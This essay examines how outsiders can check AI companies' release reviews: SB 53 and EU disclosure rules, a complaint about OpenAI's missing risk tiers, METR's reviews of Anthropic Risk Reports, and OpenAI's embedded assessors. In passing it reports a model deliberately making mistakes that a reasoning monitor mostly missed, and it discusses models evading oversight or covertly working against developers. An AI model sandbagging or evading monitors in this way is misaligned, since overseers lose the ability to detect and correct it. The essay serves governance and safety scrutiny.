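Outsiders can check a fair amount about the tests and documents that go into a release review, but very little about the review itself. Rules in California and the EU require companies to publish their procedures and some of their results. The research group METR has read internal documents and criticised them in public, and in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other groups work inside the company. None of these arrangements seems to let outsiders watch the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reach a decision. The best evidence about those decisions still comes from employees, who may risk their jobs by talking.

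### What the law makes companies publish

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. Among other things, the developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and how it uses internal governance to make sure staff follow the framework. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessment and outside evaluators' role in it. The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it should describe what kind of information it removed and why.

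Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must provide more detail than SB 53 requires, but less of it becomes public. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, shows what a signatory has to write down. The company allocates responsibility for overseeing each risk, managing it and checking that the work gets done. It completes a full report on each model before release and provides it to the EU's AI Office, but publishes only summaries, "as necessary". EU officials may therefore be able to compare a company's reasons for a release with its evidence, but the public can't.

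Companies can meet these requirements without revealing much about who decides. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the allocation of responsibility in one page. It names the subsidiaries responsible for complying with SB 53 and the EU Code, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the rest. From this, a regulator can identify which company to fine, but not which person approved a particular model. OpenAI commits to assessing the framework at least once a year, but not to publishing the assessment.

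These rules help most with the last of the five questions about depth of scrutiny, which is about what record the company keeps. They help somewhat with the first, because a transparency report contains some of the results that the reviewers received. But a company can comply without telling the public how long its reviewers had or whether they changed anything.

### The missing risk tiers

A published framework lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made such a comparison in September 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group alleged OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

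The allegation concerns the risk tiers, numbered 1 to 3, in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI published the framework in May, then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It didn't assign a tier to any of them in their system cards. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

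OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework.

The missing tiers make little practical difference for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI defines Tier 2 in almost the same words as High capability in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 in almost the same words as Critical. Readers can therefore infer that Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, belongs in Tier 3. OpenAI hasn't defined tiers for harmful manipulation yet, so it had none to publish.

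The allegation is much stronger on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework covers some of that danger under AI research, but only the newer framework has a separate rating for a model's ability to deceive people or evade oversight. A Tier 2 model can, among other things, reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including by a monitor that reads its reasoning. In OpenAI's experiment with Astra, such a monitor missed most of the model's deliberate mistakes. Tier 2 is therefore a serious possibility for Astra, although a monitor that also saw its actions did much better in another test. Readers of the system card couldn't tell whether OpenAI had considered that possibility.

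OpenAI's best defence is probably the wording of its framework. It committed to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It promised to publish "details" of its assessments, but not explicitly the tiers. But it also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category before it accepts a risk. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned a loss-of-control tier to Astra and kept it private, or never assigned one. If it kept a tier private, the only failure may be one of disclosure. Never assigning one would be much worse, because the reviewers would have skipped a step that OpenAI had told regulators it would take.

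Only California's attorney general can enforce this part of the law, and no decision on the allegation appears to be public. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their own rules and only have to follow them. This gives companies a reason to write vague rules, because a critic can easily tell when a company hasn't published a number it promised but will struggle to show that it didn't do what was "appropriate".

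### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk claims

Outsiders who can read a company's internal documents can also assess whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have to approve. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR saw some non-public material and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the claim.

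A second review, from October 20, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

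In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophe. The report's reviewers called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

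The disagreement about reasons matters more than the agreement about the rating. Good safeguards and alignment might keep the next model safe too, but limited ability can't be relied on to do so, because Anthropic is working to make each model more capable than the last. The RSO and the chief executive could therefore have reached the right answer in August for a reason that won't hold for a later model.

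The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how a monitor fails could help someone get past it. But the redactions made the monitoring look better than it was, and readers couldn't have known this from the public version alone.

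METR's reviewers worked only from the internal Risk Report and described their review as "relatively lightweight", so they mostly checked Anthropic's argument and not the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear, but it would be better if the company under review couldn't suppress the result.

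The terms had improved by November 5, when METR published a third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

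METR's finding bears on the judgement in Anthropic's record that is hardest to check, the RSO's conclusion in April that Mythos Preview couldn't yet speed up AI research enough to cross a similar threshold. METR was assessing later models, so its finding doesn't show that the RSO was wrong about Mythos Preview. But well-informed outsiders who saw much of the same evidence as Anthropic were less sure that its models are below such a threshold.

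These reviews are the best available evidence of what the internal reviewers received. METR read the document that Anthropic's executives had to approve, and found parts of it weak. It also compared the full record with the public one. But the reviews contain little about how long the executives spent on the decision or whether anyone objected. They also came out three months or more after the date they assessed, too late to change that decision, though they can influence Anthropic's next one.

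METR also examined several developers at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of particular releases. This schedule suits assessing dangers that arise inside a company, but it makes the exercise a poor test of any one release review.

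### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Until recently, outside testers mostly examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late to catch incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, and that they miss weaknesses in how a company monitors its models. On September 12, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

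Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for such work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to fix any problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise exploit, but it's harder to justify for a finding that a review was careless.

On November 16, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

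| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI grants; a second assessment, of monitoring, should follow |
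| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, without pay |

Apollo, METR and Transluce are the most relevant to release reviews because they can check the quality of the evidence that reaches the SAG. For example, if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss a common kind of deception, the SAG's past conclusions about deceptive models would look less reliable. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, as Mowshowitz pointed out.

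Transluce has published the clearest terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI may ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The last restriction is serious because the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model.

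If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises it with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the SSC, or to the SSC directly. The SSC will also receive the full, unredacted findings, which could help its members because they will get a technical report that management didn't write. But it would be awkward for the assessors to examine the SSC itself, because if management refused to give them the SSC's records, they would have to appeal to the SSC.

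None of the published terms includes access to the deliberations of the SAG or the SSC. Transluce will see "safety case documentation", and OpenAI mentions technical documents and conversations with researchers and engineers in its announcement. The SAG may also have used some of this material. But an assessor can't learn from a transcript of a failed test whether the SAG read it, argued about it or recommended a delay that the chief executive rejected.

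Conversations with staff might fill some of that gap, but OpenAI controls them closely. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

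OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected a finished system within two months, and OpenAI didn't have to give outsiders this access. But the access is clearly less than Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

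OpenAI and Apollo were disputing their arrangement by early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". It also quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, who called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended. Chen was disappointed that Apollo had gone public while the two sides were still talking. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

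In its announcement, OpenAI promised Apollo access to multiple selected models and training checkpoints for the first stage alone. Apollo is also supposed to examine whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use, which it could hardly do with access to only one part of one model's training. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo won't be able to answer all four of its questions. OpenAI may still widen the access, however, and only the two parties know exactly what they agreed.

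For now, the assessors can mainly tell outsiders what reviewers receive. They could eventually help show whether reviews change outcomes, if the SSC held back a model because of an assessor's report and let the assessor disclose it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in decisions. None of the terms published so far requires OpenAI to delay a release because of what an assessor finds.

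### What employees can report

Employees can answer the questions that outsiders can't settle by the other routes. For example, a member of the SAG's staff would know how many days the group had to review a release and whether its objections changed anything.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, the developer can't retaliate against them for reporting it. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or can investigate the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

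These protections fit release reviews rather badly. If the SAG advised against releasing a model and the chief executive released it anyway, that wouldn't by itself be a breach, because OpenAI's policy allows the chief executive to reject the advice. To be protected, an employee who reported the release would need reasonable cause to believe it posed a serious danger, which is the point on which the SAG and the chief executive had disagreed. A rushed review would be even harder to report, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set a minimum length for reviews.

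The public may not hear about a valid report, because the attorney general doesn't have to publish individual complaints. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about them. Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on the law's list of recipients, so an employee who goes to them can't rely on this protection.

That gap matters in the case of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. TechCrunch reported in October 2026 that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with METR. In their open letter, the researchers denied leaking to the press and said they believed they had acted within the scope of their jobs.

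The two accounts may not conflict on the basic facts, because METR isn't the press. The dispute could be about whether the researchers had permission to tell METR what they did. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in not letting each employee decide which outside group receives its secrets, even when the group is reputable and the motive is good. But METR had recently worked with OpenAI on testing its monitors, and staff who deal with an outside evaluator have to tell it something. If the limits on what they could share were unclear, dismissal was a harsh response. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had told them about the rules.

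SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected a disclosure to METR, even if the information had revealed a serious danger. It also isn't clear that the researchers were trying to report one.

The dismissals came a month before OpenAI invited METR into the company, and whether or not they were justified, they could make the embedded assessments less useful. An employee who remembers them will presumably want written permission before telling an assessor anything that might embarrass management. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who isn't on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with the assessors, even in private. OpenAI could let any employee talk to the assessors in confidence and still keep control of its secrets by checking only what the assessors want to publish.
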